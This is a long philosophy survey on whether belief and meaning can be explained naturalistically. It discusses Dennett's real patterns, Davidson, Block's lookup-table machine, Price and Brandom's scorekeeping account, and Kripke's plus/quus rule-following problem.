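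Dennett gave a well-known example in *Brainstorms* (1978). A programmer had complained that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. This was useful to know because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But no line of the code contained an instruction like "get the queen out early". The tendency came from the combined effect of many other instructions.

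Fodor thinks that a belief must be something like a sentence written in the brain. The chess program contains no such sentence. Dennett (1991) adds in *Real Patterns* that a well-designed system can follow a rule that isn't written down anywhere inside it. For example, birds' wings conform to principles of aerodynamics that aren't stored in the bird.

Dennett argues that saying the program thinks something about its queen is more than a convenient way to talk, because there are real patterns in what such systems do. He illustrates this with pictures of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, which produces five black bars. He then spoils the pictures to different degrees with random dots. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the picture isn't too badly spoiled, a shorter message can describe the bars and list the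 exceptions. In the worst picture, the list of exceptions is so long that this saves nothing. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anybody has found it.

Dennett applies this to the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of squares, each either on or off. At every step, a square with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a square with exactly two stays as it is, and all others go off. Anyone who knows which squares are on can use this rule to predict every later step. Some groups of squares seem to crawl across the grid, and in principle someone could use them to build a chess-playing computer of something like ten trillion squares. A person who realised that it was playing chess could predict its moves with far less calculation by looking for good ones, though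 she would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly.

This example helps with the placement problem. The rule for the squares covers everything that happens on the grid, yet someone who knew only the rule could easily miss the chess. Dennett thinks beliefs are about as real as centres of gravity. Astrologers also claim to see patterns, but he points out that nobody has got rich by betting on them.

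It is less clear that Dennett can explain why beliefs are open to criticism. Suppose a neighbour saw the woman read the holiday notice and predicted that she would stay at home. If she sets out anyway, Dennett can treat this as noise, like a stray white dot in a black bar. But we criticise the woman, whereas we would not criticise bread for being late. Dennett can say that the pattern is a rational one, so she has departed from a standard of rationality. He still has to explain why she should meet that standard, beyond the fact that people who meet it are easier to predict. He suggests that selection favours such patterns because they are good design, but this brings back the question of whether biological functions can explain reasons.

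### Does a believer need language?

Dennett ascribes simple beliefs to simple systems. Davidson thinks a creature can have beliefs only if it has language and understands what it is for a belief to be mistaken.

In "What Thought Requires", Davidson describes how flies dodge a swatter by adjusting their wings with great speed and accuracy, but he doesn't believe they are thinking. Octopuses can learn to respond differently to the letters V and W. If an octopus later goes to the wrong letter, Davidson says it has made a mistake only by our classification, because whatever it does will fit some rule or other. To have the concept of a V, the octopus would have to understand that whether something is a V doesn't depend on what the octopus takes it to be. So a believer needs the idea of getting things wrong, which means having some concept of belief.

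Davidson thinks we can get this idea only from other people. Suppose two people repeatedly see a lion and hide, each in view of the other. Each comes to connect the lion with the other's reaction. If one day only one of them hides, each can compare their own reaction with the other's, which makes it possible to think that somebody is wrong. Davidson holds that thought also requires language, with words such as "all" and "some" and pronouns for keeping track of objects. He saw no reason in principle why someone couldn't build a thinking machine, though in 2001 he was sure that no machine could yet think.

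Many people will find Davidson's standard for belief too strict. Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat, loses sight of it and barks up at the wrong tree. We would naturally say that the dog thinks the cat is up there. Davidson asked whether, if that tree is also the oldest in sight, the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. We don't know how to answer, and he took this as a sign that the dog has nothing as definite as a belief. Dennett can say instead that the dog has a rough sort of belief, which our sentences describe too precisely.

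Davidson seems right that we can't ask a dog to reconsider its reasons. But he moves from the claim that believers must be able to make mistakes to the claim that they must be able to recognise them. Defenders of teleosemantics would accept only the first. They think a frog can be wrong about a fly because of what natural selection favoured, which doesn't depend on how we classify things or on what the frog understands. The second claim is more convincing as an account of what it takes to respond to reasons as reasons. The woman can see that the notice counts against her belief only if she understands that it might be false.

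### Rival interpretations

Davidson and Dennett both accept that two interpretations can fit all the evidence equally well. Critics infer that there is then no fact about what a person believes. Davidson answers that air can be at both 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius, and nobody concludes from this that temperature isn't real. In the same way, two good interpretations use different sentences to describe the same facts.

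Dennett thinks the disagreement can go deeper. He imagines Brown and Jones, who each have a theory about the beliefs and desires of a woman named Ella. Both predict her actions very well, but they treat different actions as noise. Brown might predict that she will kill herself, and Jones that she won't. If she does, Brown was right this time, but Jones may have been right as often on other occasions. Dennett holds that there may be no further fact about which of them has described Ella's real beliefs.

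The comparison with temperature is a good answer to the milder kind of indeterminacy, but it doesn't help with Ella, because two thermometers never give different predictions about whether the pond will freeze. It is also not obvious that cases like hers occur, since two theories that differ on something so important would have to remain equally good after years of talking to her. Millhouse (2021) tries to make Dennett's view more realist by asking how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a given pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short computer program should be able to do the interpreting. This test would at least rule out far-fetched interpretations, though two rival programs might be equally short.

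### People who reason badly

In an experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman named Linda. Most participants judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If people make such elementary mistakes, it may seem wrong to assume that they are rational.

Interpretationists can reply that we know this was a mistake only because we take the subjects to have understood "and", "likely" and "bank teller". We assume they did because they normally use these words sensibly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism* distinguishes a strong form of charity, on which the interpreter should find as much agreement as possible, from a weaker form, on which she should avoid attributing errors she can't explain. The weaker form is easier to defend because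 it allows for plenty of mistakes, provided we can understand how someone came to make them.

Self-deception is harder to explain. Suppose the woman read the notice and understood it, but wanted bread so badly that she persuaded herself the shop was open. Her desire caused the belief but gave her no reason to think it true. Davidson explained such cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, by supposing that a mind is loosely divided, so that conflicting attitudes can exist in separate parts, each of them mostly coherent. This fits the cases but makes charity harder to test, because an interpreter who can add divisions whenever she likes will never have to admit that someone is simply irrational. Davidson concedes in his chapter on the science of rationality that the Unified Theory can't explain irrationality.

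### Thermostats and lookup tables

If being predictable in the right way is all it takes to be a believer, too many things may count as believers. *Dennett’s Ark*, in the London Review of Books, notes that Dennett sometimes takes the intentional stance even towards a thermostat. We could say that the thermostat believes the room is cold and wants it to be warmer.

Davidson can easily exclude the thermostat, because it has no language and no concept of error. Dennett prefers to say that there is no sharp line between thermostats and people, but his account of patterns gives him a way to distinguish them. "It turns on the heating below 18 degrees" is as short and accurate as any description of the thermostat's beliefs, so attributing beliefs to it does not simplify anything. Attributing beliefs to people makes their behavior much easier to predict. If you throw a brick at someone, you can easily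 predict from what she believes and wants that she will duck, but it is practically impossible to work this out from the light reaching her eyes and the signals in her nerves.

In 1981, Ned Block posed a harder case by imagining a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whenever someone says something to it, it looks up a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and gives the next line. Its answers would be as good as a person's, but most people would agree with Block that it understands nothing.

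Dennett answers that nobody could build Block's machine. Even if there were only a thousand sensible things to say at each turn, there would be 10⁶⁰ conversations of twenty turns, far more than the atoms in the Earth. Anything that talked sensibly for long would have to produce its answers more efficiently. This is a good reason not to expect to meet such a machine, but Block asked whether it would have beliefs if it existed. Its conversation would contain the same patterns as a person's, so it would seem to pass Dennett's test for having beliefs.

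Davidson can exclude the machine because of its history, since it has never had anything to do with bread or shops and so its words aren't about them. Dennett could exclude it because of how it works inside, by requiring that a believer produce its behaviour economically. Both answers seem reasonable, but they make having beliefs depend on more than how well the intentional stance predicts what something does now.

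## Norms as features of human practice: Price and Brandom

While Davidson and Dennett ask what an interpreter can find in someone's behaviour, Huw Price and Robert Brandom ask what people are doing when they interpret and criticise one another. When the neighbour says that the woman had no good reason to think the shop was open, Price asks why creatures like us talk about reasons at all, rather than what in the world the word "reason" stands for. Brandom gives a detailed answer, in which he compares conversation to a game whose players keep score.

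### Does "reason" have to stand for something?

In "Naturalism without Representationalism," published in De Caro and Macarthur's 2004 collection, Price argues that the placement problem comes from an assumption about language. Philosophers notice that people talk about reasons, and they assume that such talk works by standing for something. Price calls this assumption *representationalism*. It leads philosophers to look for what the talk stands for among the things that natural scientists describe. Without it, Price thinks, they would have had nothing to look for.

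A. J. Ayer's account of ethics illustrates another way that talk might work. Ayer thought that someone who says "Stealing is wrong" is expressing a feeling against stealing, much as if she had said "Boo to stealing!" If he was right, we can explain the remark by explaining the feeling and why people express it, without having to find wrongness anywhere in the world.

An *object naturalist*, in Price's terms, looks for reasons, values and meanings in the world the natural sciences describe. A *subject naturalist* studies human beings as natural creatures and asks what they do when they talk about reasons, values and meanings. Price thinks subject naturalism comes first, because whether our words work by standing for things is a question about human beings. Object naturalists assume that words do work this way, and the assumption may be false.

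Price avoids the conclusion that reasons aren't real by adopting a *deflationary* theory of truth, on which "It's true that she had a reason" means no more than "She had a reason". Ayer denied that moral claims could be true, but on this theory he didn't need to, because anyone who opposes stealing can say it's true that stealing is wrong. Price can therefore agree that the woman really had a reason to doubt that the shop was open. We find out whether she did by thinking about the notice, whereas we study people to find out why they talk about reasons.

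One difficulty is that we can raise the placement problem without mentioning words. We can ask whether there are any reasons without asking what "reason" refers to. Jonathan Knowles raised an objection of this kind in *Global expressivism and the flight from metaphysics* (2017), arguing that W. V. Quine's philosophy, or something close to it, is a coherent way to place things in the scientific world without representationalism. In *Anti-Representationalism, Naturalism, and Placement Metaphysics* (2023), he no longer finds such objections convincing once we look at the whole debate.

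His later view seems right if we take Price to be offering an alternative to object naturalism, not a proof that it is impossible. Without any theory of reference, Rosenberg can still insist that physics covers everything. But he then needs some other reason for this claim, and he has to accept the problems that come with reducing or eliminating reasons. Price avoids those problems, provided his own view is coherent, which Knowles discusses only briefly.

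### Local and global expressivism

Simon Blackburn is an expressivist about ethics, causal necessity and probability. He calls his position *quasi-realism*, because he wants to explain why moral remarks look like descriptions although their function is to express attitudes. His expressivism is *local*, since it covers only some kinds of talk, whereas Price's is *global* and covers physics too.

Price (2023), in *Gibbard on Quasi-realism and Global Expressivism*, gives two reasons for extending expressivism to all statements. If calling a sentence true adds nothing to it, Blackburn can't say that physicists' claims are true in some more serious sense than moral claims. And if he can explain why people express moral opinions as statements and call them true or false, the same explanation should work for statements about electrons. Simpson (2023), in *Should expressivists go global?*, argues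 that neither reason succeeds. The second does look incomplete, because talk about electrons could share that explanation with moral talk and still differ from it in some important way.

Price accepts that there is a difference, and marks it by distinguishing two kinds of representation:

- Something is an *e-representation* if its job is to vary with some condition around it, as the needle of a fuel gauge varies with the petrol.
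- Something is an *i-representation* if it has a place in a network of other representations, for example because some sentences follow from it and it rules out others.

On this view, every statement is an i-representation, but only some are also e-representations. "The door is locked" is both, while "She should have read the notice" is only an i-representation. Price uses the distinction to separate two puzzles that look alike. One, about e-representation, is whether a frog's visual system tracks flies or small dark objects. The other is whether "gavagai" denotes rabbits or undetached parts of rabbits, which is a question about how to interpret a speaker, and so about i-representation.

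### "London" and "goodness"

Allan Gibbard, another expressivist about ethics, thinks the two kinds of representation coincide in factual talk. In his view, for a word like "London" to denote something is just for it to *track* that thing, and tracking is a real relation between the word and the world.

Gibbard's argument starts from translation. An English speaker can learn from deflation that "London" denotes London, but not what her French friend Pierre's word "Londres" denotes. For that, she also needs to know that the two words refer to the same thing. Gibbard explains why they do by saying that both track the same city. He can't explain "goodness" and the French "bonté" this way, because he doesn't think either word tracks anything. On his account, they refer to the same thing because people use them in corresponding ways to express favour.

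Price answers that if sameness of use is enough for "goodness", it is enough for "London". The rules for using "London" may well involve keeping track of a city, but a rule can mention a causal link even if denoting doesn't consist in that link. In an example Price borrows from Michael Williams, a speaker who reports colours competently must be reliably disposed to say "That's red" only when something red is in view. This is an informative account of how to use the word, but it would no longer be informative if we replaced it with "She must reliably use 'red' to denote red things".

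Price also points out that, in ethics, Gibbard has to distinguish what causes a remark from what it denotes. People usually say "That's good" because they approve of something. If a remark were about its usual cause, "That's good" would mean "I approve of that", and moral judgments would be reports about the speaker's own mind. Gibbard doesn't want to say this, and Price sees no reason to treat the causes of factual remarks differently.

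This is a strong reply to Gibbard, who shares most of Price's assumptions. It is weaker against Millikan, who would say that colour words differ from moral words because "red" is about what regularly causes its use, and that this needs explaining. Price wants scientists to study tracking too, and doubts only that they will arrive at a theory of denotation. He also warns that nobody yet has a settled theory of tracking, and the long disagreement about the frog supports him.

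### Commitments and entitlements

Price thinks that the general function of statements is, roughly, to help people in a community align their opinions, and he welcomes Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) as an account of how statements do this. Brandom begins with what a person does in making a statement and tries to explain its content from that, rather than beginning with the content and then asking how people use it.

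To assert something, on Brandom's account, is to undertake a *commitment*. The speaker becomes answerable for the claim, and others may ask her to defend it. If she can, she has an *entitlement* to it. Everyone in a conversation keeps track of everyone's commitments and entitlements, including their own. Brandom calls this *scorekeeping*. MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, sets out the three relations that tell a scorekeeper how to change the score:

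- Commitment to one claim can bring commitment to another. Anyone committed to "The shop is open" is also committed to "Customers can get in."
- Entitlement to one claim can bring entitlement to another, unless something counts against it. If the shop usually opens at eight on Mondays, then at nine on a Monday someone may say that it is open.
- Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. "The shop is open" and "The shop is shut for the holiday" are incompatible.

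For Brandom, the content of "The shop is open" consists in its relations to other claims, such as those that follow from it and those it rules out. A parrot that squawks "open" whenever the baker raises the blind grasps none of this content, because it doesn't treat anything as following from its squawk or as ruled out by it.

Suppose the woman meets her neighbour at nine on Monday, and a postman standing nearby keeps score. Each entry in the last two columns below is a commitment, and a tick means the postman also counts the speaker as entitled to it.

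| Move | The woman's score | The neighbour's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The woman says that the shop is open. | Open ✓ Customers can get in ✓ | None |
| 2. The neighbour asks how she knows. | Open; Customers can get in | None |
| 3. The woman says that it opens at eight on Mondays. | Opens at eight on Mondays ✓ Open ✓ Customers can get in ✓ | None |
| 4. The neighbour says that it is shut for the holiday and that there is a notice in the window. | Opens at eight on Mondays ✓ Open; Customers can get in | Shut for the holiday ✓ Notice in the window ✓ |
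| 5. The woman takes back her first claim and agrees that the shop is shut. | Opens at eight on Mondays ✓ Shut for the holiday ✓ | Shut for the holiday ✓ Notice in the window ✓ |

The woman is entitled to her claim by default, loses that entitlement when the neighbour challenges her, and regains it by giving a reason. The neighbour's next remark also challenges her, because it is incompatible with what she said. The postman lets the neighbour keep her entitlement because he thinks a notice is better evidence than the usual hours. When the woman takes back "The shop is open", she also loses the commitment that customers can get in, which came with that claim although she never stated it.

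This is only the postman's score. If the baker were listening and knew that the notice was left over from last year, he would still list "Shut for the holiday" among the neighbour's commitments, but he wouldn't accept the claim himself. Brandom thinks that to take someone's belief to be false is to attribute a commitment to her without undertaking it oneself.

Scorekeeping also distinguishes a false belief from an unreasonable one. When the burst pipe closed the shop, a scorekeeper who knew about it would have attributed the belief to the woman and rejected it himself, but still counted her as entitled to it. If she had read the holiday notice, he wouldn't have counted her as entitled. Reductionists had trouble accounting for this second kind of criticism, but Brandom includes it in his account from the start.

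### Beliefs and intentions as statuses

On this account, a belief is a status, like owing someone ten pounds, and not an item inside the believer. A debtor needs a brain to borrow money, but we would not expect a brain scan to show the debt.

Brandom, in *Action Norms and Practical Reasoning*, treats intentions similarly. To form an intention is to undertake a commitment to act. In his example, nobody can intend to put a ball through a hoop without knowing what would have to be true for the attempt to succeed, so intentions depend on the same contents as beliefs. When the woman decides to buy bread, she becomes answerable for buying it, and if she comes home with only a newspaper, her family can ask her what happened.

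MacFarlane explains such statuses by Brandom's comparison with strikes in baseball. To understand what a strike is, we need to know what counts as one, such as swinging at a pitch and missing. We also need to know how strikes affect later scoring (a foul counts as a strike only if the batter has fewer than two) and what they require players to do (a batter with three strikes has to give up his turn). Once we know all this, we don't have to ask what a strike is made of.

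Lies complicate the comparison between belief and commitment. A woman who tells her neighbour that the shop is open, knowing it is shut, is answerable for what she said but doesn't believe it. A scorekeeper who sees her walk towards a different shop can also attribute to her a commitment to the claim that the first one is shut. She then has two incompatible commitments, and most people would say that only the second is her belief, because it guides what she does. If so, being answerable for a claim isn't enough for believing it.

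MacFarlane finds a related gap. Suppose the woman thinks the shop is open because her horoscope predicted a good day for shopping. When the neighbour challenges her, she cites the Monday hours, which played no part in her thinking. The postman gives her the same tick as before, because he records whether she can defend her claim, not why she made it. Yet we would criticise her for relying on the horoscope. MacFarlane concludes that inferring one thing from another has no official place in Brandom's account, even though Brandom calls it *inferentialism*. Brandom could add a column for claims that people base on other claims, but he would then have to explain what it is to base one claim on another.

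### Is the account circular?

Scorekeepers treat some moves as correct and others as incorrect. Brandom's explanation of this treatment starts with a willingness to punish people who hold commitments without entitlement. But if treating a move as incorrect is just being disposed to punish it, we have only a regularity in what people do, and people can regularly punish the wrong moves. Brandom adds that in more developed practices the punishment itself has to be appropriate, but then the explanation already contains a norm.

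Brandom holds that norms are implicit in practice. Salis (2019), in *Implicit Norms*, describes two views that Brandom is trying to avoid. If every norm were an explicit rule, people would need another rule to tell them how to apply it, which starts an endless regress. If norms were only regularities, behaving wrongly would be no different from behaving unusually. Brandom therefore holds that people can act correctly or incorrectly before anyone has put a rule into words. Hattiangadi (2003), in *Making it Implicit*, argues that this does not escape the dilemma as Brandom himself understands it. One reason to worry is that calling a practice normative doesn't explain what makes it so.

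The notion of commitment raises a similar problem. It would be circular to define being committed to a claim as having to show, when challenged, that one is entitled to that commitment. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, also rejects Brandom's claim that commitment and entitlement are analogous to obligation and permission. MacFarlane thinks that we understand Brandom's statuses through their role in the whole game, much as Davidson thinks we understand truth through its role in a theory of rational behaviour. If so, Brandom hasn't defined meaning in terms of what people do, and his account is no closer to practice than Davidson's.

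Brandom explains the content of a belief by norms for keeping score, without explaining those norms in non-normative terms. This would be a failure if he wanted a reduction, but he accepts that there are norms at every level. Lauer (2009), in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, thinks one can read *Making It Explicit* as neither reductive nor circular, but only by correcting Brandom's description of his own project.

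A bolder reply accepts the circularity and locates it in the practice itself. *From Practical Attitude to Normative Status* compares norms with paper money. A shopkeeper is right to accept a banknote because other people will accept it from him, and they are right to accept it for the same reason. The circularity is part of how money works, not a mistake in the explanation. A theorist who says what the note is worth is also taking part in the practice.

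A banknote's value is a status that nobody could find by examining the paper. The note is worth ten pounds because people generally treat it as worth ten pounds, but a shop doesn't become open because everyone treats it as open.

### Could everyone be wrong?

Brandom denies that a community has final authority over what is correct. If it did, the whole street couldn't be wrong about whether the shop is open on the holiday. No scorekeeper has a privileged view, and neither does a majority of them. The postman can attribute the belief that the shop is open to everyone on the street, including the baker, and still reject it.

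In his reply to Jürgen Habermas, *Facts norms and normative facts*, Brandom says that objectivity depends on three things working together: the difference between attributing a commitment and undertaking it, the difference between commitment and entitlement, and the role of perception and action in confronting people with incompatible commitments. For example, a woman who pulls the handle of a locked door finds herself committed to saying that it is locked, whatever she and her neighbours have been telling each other.

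A critic may say that this explains only how one person can *take* everyone else to be wrong. Suppose nobody tries the door all day, so no scorekeeper ever records the mistake. Brandom can answer that the people on the street are wrong if the shop is shut, and that this depends on the shop. "Shut" doesn't mean "what scorekeepers would call shut". This answer seems to be enough for beliefs about shops.

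This is harder to say about standards of reasoning. Imagine a town where everyone counts a horoscope as good evidence about opening hours. Their predictions will sometimes fail, but they can always blame the astrologer's arithmetic. We think they aren't entitled to their beliefs, but on Brandom's account we judge this as scorekeepers using our own standards, and the townspeople will reach the opposite verdict using theirs. Brandom would reply that nobody can judge standards without using some, as Scanlon says about reasons. The reply is fair, but it doesn't explain what makes our standards better than the townspeople's.

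### Was science ever free of norms?

Brandom and the other liberal naturalists differ from Rosenberg, but they tend to picture the natural world as he does. McDowell calls it the realm of law, and Brandom treats it as an order of causes without norms. They then add norms from somewhere else, such as upbringing or conversation. In *The Radical Naturalism of Naturalistic Philosophy of Science*, Rouse (2023) thinks they have all misunderstood science. He argues that philosophers who study scientists at work find norms throughout that work.

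One of his examples, from the philosopher Eric Winsberg, is how scientists model a material breaking. They treat it as a continuous substance at large scales and as molecules obeying classical mechanics at much smaller ones, and they use quantum mechanics where the bonds are breaking. These models contradict one another. To join them, the scientists invent "silogen" atoms, which average out the differences between silicon and hydrogen. No such atoms exist, but the scientists judge the fiction good enough for their purpose. Researchers also have to decide whether someone performed a test properly, which signals are noise, and whether an odd result refutes a law or is a tolerable exception.

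Rouse thinks the norm-free picture of science is as unrealistic as an older picture held by philosophers who followed Hume. They thought that scientists could observe only what does happen, and that claims about what *would* happen were a dubious addition. Nelson Goodman, Sellars and Carl Hempel showed that scientists rely on such claims in all their concepts and experiments.

A scientific naturalist can accept much of Rouse's argument. A surveyor follows strict rules in drawing a map, but the rules aren't features of the landscape. Similarly, a chemist has a duty to clean her glassware, but that duty isn't a property of the chemicals she studies. The argument is a more serious problem for someone who trusts physics because the evidence supports it but denies that anyone has reasons to believe anything.

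Rouse also offers a natural history of norms, which he describes as a version of Price's subject naturalism. Living things change their surroundings, which then affect how their descendants develop and evolve. Human beings grow up in surroundings that consist largely of other people's practices, including language and eventually science. He thinks the norms of these practices evolved from a simpler kind of norm, by which an organism's activity succeeds if it keeps the organism and its lineage going. This simpler kind resembles the goals that Sachs finds in cells and faces the same difficulty, since a researcher who invents her results may keep her job and feed her children but still has a reason not to invent them.

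## Are meaning and belief normative at all?

Many of the non-reductive accounts discussed so far rely on the idea that beliefs are subject to norms in a way that hearts and thermostats are not. If that is right, a complete scientific description of a woman's brain and surroundings might still leave out part of what it is for her to believe that the shop is open. Anti-normativists agree that beliefs and words can be correct or incorrect, but deny that this implies anything about what people ought to believe or say. If they are right, the best-known argument against reducing content fails. That argument, from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), starts with an addition problem.

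### Plus and quus

Suppose, unrealistically, that the woman has never added a number as large as 57. One day she buys two things that cost 68 pence and 57 pence, and works out that she owes 125. A sceptic asks how she knows that this answer fits what she has always meant by "plus". Perhaps she meant *quus*:

- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5 otherwise

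All her past sums fit both plus and quus. For example, 20 plus 30 is 50, and so is 20 quus 30. But 68 plus 57 is 125, while 68 quus 57 is 5. If she meant quus, and wants to go on using the word in the same way, she should say 5.

Kripke admits that the suggestion is crazy. But if it is false, some fact about the woman should make it false, and it is hard to say which. The sceptic grants that she perfectly remembers everything she has said and thought. She may remember a teacher telling her to put two heaps together and count them, but the sceptic can ask whether "count" meant counting or something that agrees with counting only for small heaps. A mental image or a special feeling doesn't help, because she could have had it whichever function she meant. And if nothing settled what she meant in the past, the same is true of what she means now.

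The puzzle is about thoughts as well as words. Boghossian (2003) points out in *The Normativity of Content* that someone who thinks that 68 plus 57 is 125 thinks correctly, but someone who thinks that 68 quus 57 is 125 does not. So we can't say whether the woman is mistaken until something settles which of these she thinks.

### Three charges against dispositions

The obvious reply is that she was already disposed to say 125 before anyone asked. Functionalism and Dretske's theory of information are more elaborate versions of this reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) distinguishes three objections Kripke made to it.

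One problem is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that the woman would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. The sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also extend to cases that will never arise. A glass would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, even though it would never survive the journey. Boghossian answered that we can imagine the glass there without changing it, but we might have to give the woman a brain the size of the universe to imagine her adding such numbers. What she would do with that brain doesn't show what she is disposed to do now, just as the fact that she would beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with it doesn't show that she has the potential to be world champion.

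People are also disposed to make mistakes. A man who never learned to carry says that 19 and 19 make 28. If his dispositions determine what he means, then he means some function other than addition, and his answer is correct for that function. Jared Warren proposes to count only what people would stably say in normal situations, when they are sober, rested and clear-headed. Critics object that someone could mean a function like quus and still reliably answer with the sum by mistake. They argue that Warren can't rule this out without mentioning what the person means. But this objection comes close to assuming what it has to show, since on Warren's view anyone with those dispositions must mean plus.

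Kripke's remaining objection is that dispositions concern what the woman *will* say, while what she means by "plus" determines what she *should* say. Even if she is tired and disposed to say 115, she should say 125. Kripke calls the relation of meaning to future action "normative, not descriptive".

Unlike the others, this last charge would apply even to a theory that got every answer right. David Lewis thought addition is a more natural thing to mean than quaddition, because someone who adds does the same thing with large numbers as with small ones. If Lewis could make this precise, he would have a fact that picks out plus. Kripke could still object that nothing in the theory explains why the woman ought to say 125.

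### The simple argument

Why think that an "ought" follows from what a word means? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) calls the best-known answer "the simple argument" and traces it to Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*. It goes like this:

1. When the woman says "green", the word means green.
2. If so, it is correct for her to apply "green" to a thing if and only if the thing is green.
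3. If that is what is correct, it is also what she ought to do.
4. So she ought to apply "green" to a thing if and only if it is green.

Applying a word here means saying that it is true of something, so asking "Is it green?" doesn't count. Almost nobody disputes step 2. The argument also doesn't depend on any particular theory of meaning, so if it works, every theory has to allow for its conclusion.

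The conclusion is ambiguous, however, because the "ought" can apply to a larger or smaller part of the sentence. For a given leaf, let *M* be the claim that "green" means green for her, *A* that she applies "green" to the leaf, and *G* that the leaf is green.

- Narrow: if *M*, then (she ought to do *A*) if and only if *G*.
- Intermediate: if *M*, then she ought to make it so that (*A* if and only if *G*).
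- Wide: she ought to make it so that (if *M*, then *A* if and only if *G*).

On the narrow reading, if the leaf is green, she ought to call it green, and the same goes for every other green leaf in the world. Nobody could call them all green, so if people ought to do only what they can do, the narrow reading is false. The intermediate reading has much the same problem, since she would have to apply "green" correctly to every leaf. The wide reading avoids this problem, because she can always comply by ceasing to mean green by "green". But it is odd that someone who calls a brown leaf green could correct her mistake by changing what she means.

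One could say instead that she ought to apply "green" to a thing *only if* it is green, but this is too weak. If the leaf is brown, it follows that she has no obligation to call it green, but not that she is obliged to refrain. Daniel Whiting replaces "ought" with "may", so that she may apply "green" to a thing if and only if it is green. She then doesn't have to label every leaf, but she may not call a brown one green. This seems to be the best version of the conclusion, though it still depends on step 3.

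### Does "correct" imply "ought"?

Jerry Fodor, Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss reject that step. They think "correct" in step 2 might only sort uses of a word into true and false, as we can sort objects into chairs and non-chairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normativity of Meaning and Content* point out that Merriam-Webster lists "true or accurate" and "proper or appropriate in a particular situation" as separate senses of "correct". Someone who calls a brown leaf green says something false and may also be dishonest, but the rule against dishonesty isn't part of what "green" means. Hattiangadi compares meaning with the weather, in an example Liebesman quotes in *The Normativity of Meaning*. Whether I should carry an umbrella depends on whether it is raining, but a theory of rain doesn't have to explain why I should carry one.

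Suppose a villain will kill millions of people unless someone calls Fluffy the cat a dog. Obviously someone should do it. Whiting can say that the obligation to use "dog" correctly is still there but matters less than saving lives, as when someone breaks a promise in an emergency. Hattiangadi raises cases where neither the speaker nor the audience cares whether a remark is true. She sees no obligation at all in these cases, while Whiting sees a trivial violation. Hattiangadi's view seems more plausible, because a person who breaks a promise for a good reason usually still owes someone an explanation, but a father who calls the cat a dog to make his daughter laugh doesn't owe anyone anything.

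Whiting also argues from how we use the word "correctly". If Sophie behaved correctly when she returned a lost wallet, and she correctly applied "red" to a red object, it seems to follow that she behaved correctly twice. If "correctly" had two unrelated senses, this would sound like a pun. Liebesman describes the possible reply that correctness is one property with several varieties, only some of them normative. Scarlet things and navy things are both coloured, though their colours differ. Similarly, to be correct may just be to meet some standard, and not every standard gives people a reason to meet it. Old-fashioned grammarians count it incorrect to end a sentence with a preposition, but most of us can ignore that standard.

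Boghossian has partly changed his mind. In 2003 he wrote that the claim about words has "no plausibility whatever", because someone who knowingly says something false has still made an assertion. In *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, he takes a middle position, that calling something correct evaluates it but doesn't tell anyone what to do. On this view, when a burst pipe closed the shop, the woman's belief that it was open was defective because it was false, even though she ought to have believed it given her evidence. The view fits the example well, but it doesn't help much against reductionists, because teleosemanticists already say that a heart can be defective and still think biology can explain hearts.

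Allan Gibbard, the expressivist who disagreed with Price about "London", argues from the fact that nobody ought to believe both that snow is white and that nothing is white. He thinks this follows from the meaning of "nothing" alone. Boghossian replies that it follows from a norm for belief, such as that we ought to believe what the evidence supports. To turn this into a norm for words, Gibbard has to treat believing something as accepting a sentence. That can't be true in general if infants and animals have beliefs.

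Gibbard thinks naturalists can accept that meaning is normative. In his view the *concept* of meaning is normative, but the *property* it picks out is natural. He compares this with the view that being good consists in being pleasurable. People who hold that view are making an ethical claim, but psychologists can study the property they identify with goodness. If Gibbard is right, Kripke's charge shows at most that nobody can define "means" in purely descriptive words.

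### Norms that fix content and norms that follow from it

Glüer and Wikforss (2009), in *Against Content Normativity*, distinguish two claims that people make when they call content normative. One is that norms help to determine what someone's thoughts are about, as the rules of chess determine which piece is a bishop. The other is that once a thought has a content, however it got it, certain "oughts" follow, as duties follow from being a parent. They reject both claims, but the philosophers discussed so far don't all need the same one:

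- Brandom needs norms that fix content, since he explains content by commitments and entitlements.
- McDowell relies at least on norms that follow from content. He wrote in 1984 that learning what a word means gives us an understanding that "obliges us subsequently" to judge and speak in certain ways.
- Davidson's case is disputed. His principle of charity helps to fix what people think, and it mentions rationality. Glüer and Wikforss argue that it describes what thoughts are and doesn't prescribe what anyone should think. Liebesman answers that people who find norms hard to place in nature should be just as worried by rationality here, since in other contexts it does guide what we do.
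- Most teleosemanticists fix content by biological functions, from which they think no "ought" follows.
- Scanlon needs neither claim. He wants to know whether the holiday notice was a reason to doubt that the shop was open, not what makes a belief about the shop.

Ralph Wedgwood uses norms to deal with the error problem. He holds that only a person's *rational* dispositions determine what she thinks. The man who doesn't carry can therefore still mean addition, because his habit of leaving out that step isn't rational. This account is neater than Warren's list of normal situations, but it isn't a reduction unless someone can also reduce rationality.

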